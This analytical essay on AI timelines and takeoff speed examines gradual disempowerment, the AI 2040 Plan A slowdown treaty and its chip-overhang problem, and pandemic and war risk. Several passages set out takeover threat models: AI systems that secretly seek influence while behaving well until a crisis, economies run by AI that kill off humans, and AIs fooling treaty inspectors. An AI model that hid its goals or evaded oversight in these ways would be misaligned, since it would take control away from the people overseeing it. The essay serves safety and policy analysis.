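The other steps require many organisations to use AI that can replace people in most work. If that happened quickly, people could lose their economic leverage quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes mass job loss within a decade. In the calculation above, if wealth controlled by AI doubled every year instead of growing by 10%, it would overtake people's wealth in less than four years.

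Some of the people who worry most about this process expect it to be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Christiano also conceded in the comments that the slow part of his story might look brief to an outsider, because he expects dangerous AI only shortly before an explosion in technology. In these accounts, "gradual" means that there is no single moment of takeover, however many years the process takes.

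Long AI timelines alone don't make gradual loss of human influence the central danger. If war or strict regulation kept AI out of most workplaces until 2045, people would still be doing the work. If AI spread everywhere but stayed as limited as it is in "A bright winter", institutions would still need human judgement.

Timelines matter here mainly because they affect which danger comes first. If AI research is automated in 2027, AI that could take over might arrive before most employers have changed much, so a sudden catastrophe could come first. Gradual disempowerment could still follow during the 2030s if alignment succeeded and nobody seized power. If automating research takes until 2045, weaker AI has almost two decades to change the economy and the state before a sudden takeover becomes likely.

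But if AI can't do research unaided before 2045, it can't replace everyone before then. Companies would still need human researchers, and people would probably remain better at some other difficult work. In the meantime, institutions could come to depend on AI and human skills could decline, but people would probably lose all influence only after research was automated. The remaining human experts might not protect anyone else, because a few thousand researchers could be indispensable to AI companies while everyone else had almost no bargaining power left.

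## Does a later arrival make takeoff slower or faster?

Suppose companies replace even those last researchers with AI in 2045. If superintelligence follows ten years later, people might go on losing influence gradually. If it follows within a month, there could be a sudden takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, but eighteen years later.

Many of the advantages people attribute to AI arriving late come from a slow takeoff. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower when AI arrives later, and relies on this when it argues that late arrival lowers the risk of takeover and coups. In a slow takeoff, institutions see problems earlier and can use AI they control to work on solutions. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, especially catastrophes such as pandemics, followed by concentration of power. If a late arrival led to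 a fast takeoff instead, the world would keep only the benefits of the wait itself, such as extra years of research.

### Same date, different speeds

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that even people who are relatively relaxed about AI often now expect AGI within ten years. She suspects that many of them also think it will take a very long time to transform the world. To compare such views, she suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028.

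On the fast view, AI first improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman, which takes months and changes little that outsiders can see. It then needs only months, or even days, to invent technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical production of the hardware it runs on, so progress speeds up more gradually and outsiders can see it coming, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research.

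A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably dominate all the others if that lead is worth centuries of progress in weapons, but probably not if it is worth only six months of ordinary progress. Cotra also warns that people with the very shortest timelines tend to use "AGI" to mean less capable systems. They measure takeoff from an earlier point, so they also expect it to take longer.

A 2021 comparison of seven well-known takeover scenarios distinguished them by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. Those three variables were enough, without the date of AI's arrival.

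Two of the seven stories, both by Andrew Critch, differ mainly in speed, and either could begin in 2027 or in 2045. In each, many AI systems run the economy and try to maximise production, and humans die when the systems use up things like drinking water and oxygen. In "Flash Economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, and by the second year their factories are too well defended for anyone to stop them. In "Production Web", the same process is slow enough that people have more chances to improve alignment or pass laws.

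### Why a late takeoff might be slow

Forethought's most general argument is that technical difficulty would both delay AI and slow takeoff. To see when this holds, suppose that people need two more years of work to automate AI research, that getting from there to superintelligence takes the same amount of work again, and that automated researchers do that work ten times as fast as people.

| Invented example | Wait for automated research | Length of takeoff |
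|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 years | About 10 weeks |
| Every step is nine times as hard | 18 years | About 22 months |
| Researchers spend 16 years looking for one missing idea | 18 years | About 10 weeks |

AI arrives equally late in the last two rows, but takeoff is about nine times as long in one as in the other. A late takeoff is slow only if the difficulty that delayed AI continues after AI takes over the research.

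Forethought's other argument is about how AI can speed up its own progress. AI could write better software for itself, design better chips, or run the factories that make them. Software improves fastest, because nobody has to build anything physical, and companies will probably automate that work first. If better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion, it will probably do so early. If none has happened by 2045, it is therefore more likely that an explosion also requires more and better chips, which take longer to make.

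How convincing this is depends on what happened before 2045. If AI had done most software research since 2030 and progress had stayed modest, people would have good evidence that better software isn't enough. But if companies hadn't managed to automate software research before 2045, nobody would yet have seen what fully automated software research could do.

Progress also depends on how quickly companies can add chips and researchers. Lifland told AXRP that he expects growth in both to slow a lot in the 2030s and further after that. A company that automated its research in 2028 would still be adding computing power very quickly during takeoff, and faster than one that did so in 2040.

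### Why it might be fast

However, the company in 2040 would start with far more chips. Whether they create an overhang depends on why AI was late. If AI was delayed by a lack of computing power, the first system that can do AI research will need most of the computing power available, leaving little for a sudden jump. If researchers were instead missing a method, chips will have piled up while they looked for it, and whoever finds it can use it on an enormous scale almost immediately.

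In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo questions his own group's forecasting model, saying that part of him thinks takeoff should be extremely fast on longer timelines. He cites the accumulated chips and adds that the first methods to reach the threshold would probably use computing power inefficiently. AI researchers could then make rapid progress just by finding ways to do the same thing with less computing power.

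Computing power could also jump if someone invented a much better kind of chip, investors suddenly put in far more money, or governments ended a ban on large training runs.

### A new kind of AI

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, described an extreme version of the missing-method story. He doesn't believe that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects a different paradigm to produce superintelligence, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows when.

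Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. The same design, unchanged, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method researchers haven't found yet.

He also guesses that the method would need only a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². A commenter on his essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations would cost roughly $200,000. At that price, the training run would cost about $13,000.

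Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because the new AI would start with almost no knowledge, like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Language models reach a useful level quickly by imitating what people have written, but it is less clear how they get far beyond that level.

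Most of the research would therefore happen while the new method still looked unimportant. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions. He expects the transition to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

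Byrnes compares his view with that of *AI 2027* using a rough formula from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance keeps rising, but optimisation power rises faster because AI does the research. In Byrnes's story, recalcitrance is very low once someone has found the method, so a few people are enough to make takeoff fast. AI might speed up the last part, but takeoff would be fast even without its help.

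If he is right, decades of experience with ordinary AI would not help much. He expects superintelligence to appear before anyone has put the new kind of AI to general use. Tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could afford to train it, so governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. Even a careful team with a big lead and good secrecy could probably lengthen takeoff by months at most.

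Christiano has suggested that weaker, aligned AI systems could leave a dangerous system less room to grow by first taking the opportunities it would exploit, such as insecure computers and idle chips. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence would be so much more capable that it could outbid or overpower the weaker systems.

### How plausible is the sudden breakthrough?

Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he argues that some problems are just hard. Mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof might still turn out to be short.

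His guess about computing power is easier to doubt. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to run and even train human-level AI. One commenter points out that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. The comparison is very rough, because nobody knows how much of that detail an artificial system would need.

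Another commenter notes that researchers have invented several alternatives to the standard language model design that match it but don't clearly beat it. This suggests that most gains come from scale and that researchers are not close to finding a much better method. But these designs all belong to the same general approach, so they might share a limitation that a brain-like method would not have.

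Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming software. That looks less likely after METR's October report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Language models could still stall before they automate research completely, and his scenario is most relevant if they do. A late arrival would also be more likely in that case.

### The date as evidence about the paradigm

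If AI arrives late, it is more likely to work differently from today's AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that current methods are enough to automate AI research. If they are, there is an 80% chance that it happens by 2035, and if they aren't, a 20% chance. If it hasn't happened by 2035, the chance that current methods are enough falls from 70% to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on their exact values.

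| Invented example | By 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 56% | 14% |
| A new paradigm | 6% | 24% |
| New paradigm's share of arrivals | About 10% | About 63% |

This matters because a new paradigm might be harder to align. Forethought contrasts AI trained on human text with AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, has said that the second kind looked like the path to AGI a few years before the rise of language models. Developers would have had to teach such a system how people think and what they care about before they could get it to act accordingly.

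Byrnes goes further, arguing that without a conceptual breakthrough, the AI he has in mind would be completely indifferent to whether people lived or died. One commenter is more hopeful about brain-like AI, because some humans are altruistic and developers might be able to reproduce whatever makes them so. The commenter also thinks there are many possible AI paradigms, some much safer than others.

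Forethought considers the possibility of a new paradigm but still expects takeover risk to be lower if AI arrives late. One of its main reasons is that takeoff would be slower, but that might not be true if a new paradigm arrives suddenly.

An early date doesn't guarantee that AI stays in the current paradigm either. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI greatly speeds up research. Language models might automate AI research in 2027 and replace themselves with something very different in 2028. The language models' understanding of human values would then protect people only if the models acted on it and built successors that also acted on human values.

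### What the AI Futures Model implies

The AI Futures Project's model is an attempt to calculate both the date and the speed. It gives particular weight to what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has fully automated the research, the model's takeoff speed depends largely on two quantities:

- *m* is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
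- *β* measures how quickly further improvements in software become harder to find.

If research taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed of research takes *b* times as long as the previous one, where

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, *m* is larger than *β*, *b* is below 1, and progress keeps accelerating. Lifland's median values are about 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, which makes *b* about 1.2. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take about seven and a half years with that *b*, but less than three years with the *b* of about 0.7 in the older model behind *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growth in computing power and some further gains from automated coding, so its takeoffs are faster than these figures suggest.

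The value of *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of the new model's simulations, and in 35% of those where AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027. This kind of rapid acceleration is therefore about twice as common in the model's early-arrival simulations as in its simulations overall.

Early arrival and fast takeoff go together partly because, if automation speeds up research a lot, it does so both before and after AI can work alone. But part of the connection comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption, built into the model, that when AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste. That assumption may well be realistic, but the result isn't independent evidence for it.

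In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader noted that takeoff became longer when he changed an assumption that should only have affected the years before it. One of the model's developers then delayed automated coding until about 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed a little over four years later. He concluded that the later start had lengthened takeoff, probably because computing power grows more slowly by then.

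This agrees with Forethought's expectation, but the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip factories and the wider economy, so it probably overstates how long slow takeoffs would last. The omission may matter most for late arrivals, when Forethought expects chip production to be more important. The model also treats progress as smooth growth in effective compute, so it can't account for the discovery of a method like the one Byrnes expects.

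The model's dates also depend heavily on one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether it gets progressively easier to extend the length of the tasks AI can do. Changing that parameter can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kokotajlo trusts the model even less on takeoff than on timelines, and isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

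The forecasters therefore adjust the model's results. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%. He later said on the AXRP podcast that his median was two years, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's does not give the median time between them. Lifland's median for automated coding was 2032, and his median for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter. A minority of scenarios with very long delays pushes the later median date back much more than it changes the typical gap.

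### Which combination is safest?

Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. Two writers outside the company later made the best case they could for this view, though neither fully accepted it. They argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives early, but agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, if anyone could choose it.

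They give two main reasons. First, fewer unused chips have piled up, so a sudden jump is less likely. Second, the leading companies are few, Western and fairly concerned about safety, so they might be able to agree to slow down at the critical point. Later, there could be more companies, some Chinese and some less cautious.

They then argue that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, governments usually regulate technology only after they have seen it, and people can adapt to AI as it improves. A commenter estimated that holding AI back for six months now would take about three months from the later period when AI is more capable. On that estimate, the delay is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as useful as a month before it.

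Another commenter tentatively concluded the opposite, that long timelines with a fast takeoff are safest. This person also expects early arrival to go with slow takeoff, but worries most that AI might become dangerous before anyone has solved alignment, which a long wait makes less likely, and that competition might lead companies to deploy unsafe models, which a slow takeoff gives them more time to do.

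The two sides mainly disagree about how people would use a longer takeoff. Altman's argument holds if they would spend most of it learning how to make AI safe. The opposite argument holds if they would spend most of it competing, and if researchers can make enough progress on alignment before the dangerous systems exist.

The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Anthropic's agents could do useful alignment research only because capable models already existed, which suggests that later months are worth more for that research. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to delay training and alarmed the public, as supporters of a slow takeoff would hope. But companies are still racing, and governments have not imposed binding limits on AI development.

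Nobody can simply choose how fast takeoff will be, either. A third commenter illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In one, technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they hurry. In the other, hurrying prevents an overhang and raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is therefore 25% with hurrying and 3% with holding back. Almost all of this difference comes from the jump to 50%, which the commenter offers only as a guess. If hurrying raised the chance to 6% instead, the two policies would be equally good.

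Both sides of this debate assume that early arrival makes takeoff slower, but Forethought and the AI Futures Project's model imply the reverse. If they are right, waiting would give more time both before and during takeoff, and the main argument for hurrying would fail.

### Four combinations

The case for a slower takeoff is somewhat stronger if AI arrives late because every step is hard, and the case for a faster one is stronger if the delay came from one important missing idea. Forecasters who predict AI in 2045 rarely say which of these they assume, so it is safer to consider date and speed separately.

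A catastrophe can be sudden even if takeoff is slow. In one of Christiano's scenarios, AI systems improve gradually and spread through society, and many of them secretly seek influence. They behave well for years, until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes some of them to fail and the failures spread to the rest. People then lose control quickly, without any sudden jump in capability beforehand. This could happen whether AI arrives early or late, but a late arrival gives society more time to become dependent on such systems first.

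The least familiar combination is a late arrival with a fast takeoff. People might have lived with weaker AI for twenty years and become confident that they could manage it, while a few researchers worked on a method that hardly anyone else paid attention to.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival (about 2027)** | Gradual disempowerment during the 2030s, as companies and countries compete to replace people; possibly a misaligned takeover after years of warnings | Misaligned takeover, or a seizure of power by the few people who control the leading AI |
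| **Late arrival (about 2045)** | Gradual disempowerment, already well advanced when AI research is automated; possibly extreme power concentration, more likely through China than the US | Sudden misaligned takeover, perhaps by a new kind of AI, in a society that already depends on older systems |

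## What changes when the delay is a political choice?

A treaty could also lead to a late and sudden takeover, even if nobody invents a new kind of AI. If governments agree to hold AI back while factories keep making chips, capability could jump as soon as the agreement fails.

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In this scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. *AI 2040* assumes that the US government follows its advice, then predicts what would happen.

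*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a story in which AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal that China accepts. In the first year, both countries declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all training, while existing models keep serving customers. Most other countries join, and research restarts in 2030 under new rules. By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field. The countries hold it at that level for five years while researchers work on alignment, then cautiously let it advance in 2040.

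The AI Futures Project's own forecasts are now earlier than this schedule assumes. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, started from his median date of 2030, which Kokotajlo already thought was rather late. By November the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, a president who waited until 2029 to negotiate would be doing so after AI could already replace the researchers.

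### The four principles

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he ranks the dangers of building superintelligence in this order: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons. Plan A's principles mainly address the first three.

The first principle is to buy time, which mostly guards against loss of control. Countries give up intelligence explosions and let AI improve at a more ordinary pace, so researchers can stop when something looks wrong. This should also make war less likely, because China and Russia would have less reason to fear that American superintelligence was about to undermine their governments.

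Under the second, total research transparency, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot unsafe methods and see which values a company is training into its AI. A company head would find it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in the AI.

The third principle is to spread AI broadly, so that no president or handful of company heads controls the only powerful systems. Kokotajlo expects this to happen because the slower pace and the published research would let dozens of companies in many countries catch up.

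All of this would make a renewed race more dangerous, so the fourth principle is reversibility. The countries get most of their progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. If the deal ends, they are supposed to destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

### What the authors think of its chances

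Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario's supplements in October, reports the authors' estimate as 3–15%. The authors may have changed their minds, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo had already revised his own estimate by early August.

The supplements also compare Plan A with other policies the US could adopt in 2029. The table shows Lifland's median estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover, assuming the US attempts each policy from early that year. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

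| Policy | What the US does | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | 72% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | Sabotages China's projects and uses the extra lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| Plan C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
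| Plan D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His 72% implies a 28% chance of takeover, whereas Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. The gap may be partly because Lifland's figure includes attempts that governments carry out badly. Neither number isolates the chance that the deal collapses, because AI could also escape control even if every country kept its promises.

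### Gradual disempowerment in ten years

Life under the slowdown changes faster than at any time in history. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and later the countries cap growth at one doubling a year. AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035.

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Hamamoto reads the October version as having 52% employment in 2033 and 17% in 2038. The scenario has been revised since July, which may explain the difference, but in both versions most people lose their jobs within a few years.

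The government charges companies for permits to run chips and robots, and pays most of the money to citizens. Each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that any economy could grow by 50% in a year. If he is right, the payments would be much smaller, but people would probably lose their jobs more slowly.

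In this scenario, much of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect does happen, and it takes less than a decade. By 2037 the government hardly needs anyone's labour or income tax, and citizens depend on it for nearly all their income. People outside the US have even less leverage. Their average payment in 2035 is $9,000, under 1% of what an American gets. The scenario describes this gap as a concession to political reality, not as fair.

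People in the scenario keep some protections. Dozens of companies sell similar AI and outsiders can inspect how they trained it, so no single company can easily manipulate an election. Most of the people who used to do the work are still alive and could do it again. Kokotajlo also expects customs and politics to change more slowly than the economy because humans still think at their usual speed. But he thinks AI advisers would speed this up a lot.

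Until 2040, governments can also still shut the AI down. But doing so in 2037 would stop most of the economy, so they might never dare to. After 2040, they hand over so much to AI that humans could no longer shut it all down. This is meant to be a deliberate choice, which people make only once they have good evidence that AI is aligned. That would make it different from drifting into dependence, although by then most voters would have lived for several years on what AI produced.

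### How fast a broken deal could turn into superintelligence

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The overhang of chips grows every year the deal lasts.

Davidson takes his figures from the AI Futures Project. The world's computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if computing power has grown by a factor of *C*, the explosion speeds up by

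5^(log₁₀ *C*)

A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, which gives 5² = 25. A 10,000-fold increase gives 5⁴ = 625. The next table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. It also includes two columns that assume extra chips help less than the AI Futures Project estimates.

| When the deal breaks | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Length if each tenfold step gives a 5-fold speed-up | If it gives 3-fold | If it gives 2-fold |
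|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 23 days |

The figure of 14 hours is a rough estimate. It could be anything from five hours to a day and a half within the AI Futures Project's range for how quickly computing power grows after 2034. Nobody knows how much 10,000 times as many chips would speed up AI research, and some experiments might take days however many chips they used. But even the most cautious column leaves only about three weeks in 2040, which is very little time for two governments to find out what has happened and agree on a response.

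The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Companies must publish new algorithms, and the countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. To prevent a monopoly, the plan also helps more companies and countries reach the frontier, which increases the number that could cheat and makes the deal harder to police.

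This would make the deal unstable even if no country wanted superintelligence. A government that suspected a rival of starting a secret intelligence explosion would have only days to respond, and might start its own first for fear of being crushed. If the deal broke this way, the most likely catastrophes would be misaligned takeover and a seizure of power, as in the early-arrival scenarios, but with much less warning.

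### Destroying the data centres

The authors knew about this problem, which Davidson raised with them before they published. They propose what they call mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, where the US could easily reach them, and the US would build its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the computing power they had added, and any race would restart from roughly the chips they had before.

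Larsen accepts that this safeguard has to work. In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, he argues that adding so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are dangerous enough to justify scaling up quickly, inspectors can reliably detect cheating, and the threat of destruction is reliable.

Davidson doubts the last two. An explosion that takes less than two weeks might be over before inspectors noticed it. Even if they noticed halfway through, the cheating country could copy its best models and methods to somewhere safe, and would have a big lead when everyone rebuilt. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways to fool the inspectors.

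Destroying the data centres quickly could be just as hard. The cheating country might fly in troops to defend them, or might have secretly disabled the mechanism that stops its chips. Involving more countries would make this harder still. For example, if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the US would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson's biggest worry is that neither country would order an attack if the other broke the deal. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. But if the US broke the deal, China would have to attack knowing that it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the US could soon rebuild. By then, these would make up most of both countries' physical economies.

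The order could even weaken China's position. In the scenario, the US has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. But each country keeps older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and the US has 80% of these stored chips while China has 8%. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from having a little over half as much computing power as the US to having a tenth as much.

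Davidson suggests that countries could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world economy. The plan would also require people to trust AI with an enormous decision during a delay that exists because they can't trust it yet.

### Why pessimists worry less about this

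Someone who is already 99% sure that the default path ends in extinction has almost nothing to lose from a faster explosion. Davidson contrasts this person with someone who puts the default risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of computing power to prevent a software explosion. For the second person, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

The following invented numbers show how differently the two should judge the same deal.

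| Invented example | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with no deal | 75% | 10% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 10% | 5% |
| Risk if the deal breaks | 95% | 60% |
| Overall risk if the deal has a 30% chance of breaking | 35.5% | 21.5% |

The deal halves the pessimist's risk and doubles the optimist's. The pessimist should want it if its chance of breaking is below about 76%, while the optimist should want it only if that chance is below about 9%. People may therefore disagree about Plan A even when they agree on how likely it is to break.

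### Freezing chips instead

Davidson would start with the reverse of Plan A, banning new chip factories and any increase in computing power while letting software improve slowly. That would leave far fewer spare chips for anyone who cheats.

Limiting computing power has two drawbacks. With enough of it, developers can build very large models that reason in readable text, but a limit would make them rely sooner on smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. Secret projects would also benefit more, because better software is easier to steal than a data centre.

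Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he argues that countries can change course more easily if they start with software. They can build more data centres if unreadable models prove too hard to align. If they start with data centres and then find that inspections don't work, they would have to destroy valuable equipment that nobody wants to give up.

Neither approach would do much against the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which takes little computing power to train, and transparent research could spread the method around the world in a day. Supporters of Plan A can reply that most improvements in algorithms have so far worked best with a lot of computing power, but Byrnes argues that the next important one won't.

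### A stronger China

If the deal broke down, China would be in a much better position than if there had been no deal. It would have nearly caught up with the US in computing power and would know all the published algorithms. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant, and that this would probably mean a single global dictator. Even if both sides destroyed their new data centres, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips.

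Davidson thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger, and he remains sympathetic to the plan. But a political delay could make extreme concentration of power through China more likely for a reason unrelated to China's own industrial growth.

### Would anyone sign it, and would it last?

Past nuclear agreements offer mixed evidence about how long such a deal can last. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, notes that the START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades, until the last one expired in 2026, whereas the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years (Hamamoto). He thinks the plan's biggest risk is moving so slowly that the deal falls apart before the plan is complete.

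Checking for hidden chips is the more promising part. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and Rodriguez and Cox report that inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the chips inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, cheating also becomes harder over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, highlights the scenario's prediction that AI will become good at telling when people lie, so that officials who refuse a test look suspicious. Lie detection would help only if governments agreed to let a rival question their leaders.

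Getting a deal in the first place may be harder. A METR staff member writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. In November President Trump rejected global regulation that might constrain AI, and Plan A requires much more than such regulation.

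A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the project has overlooked a more likely outcome, a government takeover of the AI companies. Politicians competing to look tough on an unpopular industry might find that more attractive than a treaty with China. A takeover would make a deal easier to enforce at home, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one government's control, which is one of the dangers the plan is supposed to prevent.

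Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees. He told Lawfare that the US should probably regulate its own companies first, and that a working system at home would make a deal more likely. In August his group suggested that companies might, for example, have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, or automate research only with models at least nine months old. He thinks such rules would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development, which he found very encouraging.

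Domestic regulation wouldn't require inspectors in China, but a new president could repeal it. Computing power would also keep growing while the regulation was in force, so repealing it could release an overhang, just as breaking a treaty could.

### An indefinite halt

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, in which countries stop making frontier AI more capable for at least several years and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running. Secret projects appear, but most scientists come to see AI research as taboo, like human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

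The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A. Its rules are simpler, so inexperienced regulators are less likely to get them wrong. But they expect even a well-run version to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. Researchers would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would have had only older models to study. Whether that matters depends on how much they can learn from weaker AI, and on whether the more capable models in Plan A are safe to study.

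Some supporters of a halt would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. This would remove most of Davidson's dry wood, so a later race would start much more slowly. However, a secret stock of chips would be more valuable when hardly anyone else had them, so governments would have to search harder for small projects and keep searching for decades.

A halt would slow the loss of human influence but not stop it. Kokotajlo thinks that if AI never improved beyond the models of July 2026, it would still change society over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did (Rodriguez and Cox).

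## Do engineered pandemics and war become more likely with each year of waiting?

If humanity waits twenty more years for superintelligence, it also faces twenty more years of other dangers, including engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. An aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent both, so some people who fear these dangers want it sooner.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes between state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is about the same every year, so waiting twice as long means roughly twice the risk. Step risk comes all at once, at a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence doesn't add to the step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare, but the world would accumulate more state risk in the meantime.

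### A year of research against a year of danger

McAleese (2022) tried to quantify this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He also guessed that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by one percentage point. At that rate, it would take about fifty years to eliminate the risk.

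He took his figures for other dangers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe per century | How McAleese classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | State risk |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State risk |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State risk |
| Climate change; other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | State risk |
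| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Step risk |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | Step risk |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | Step risk |

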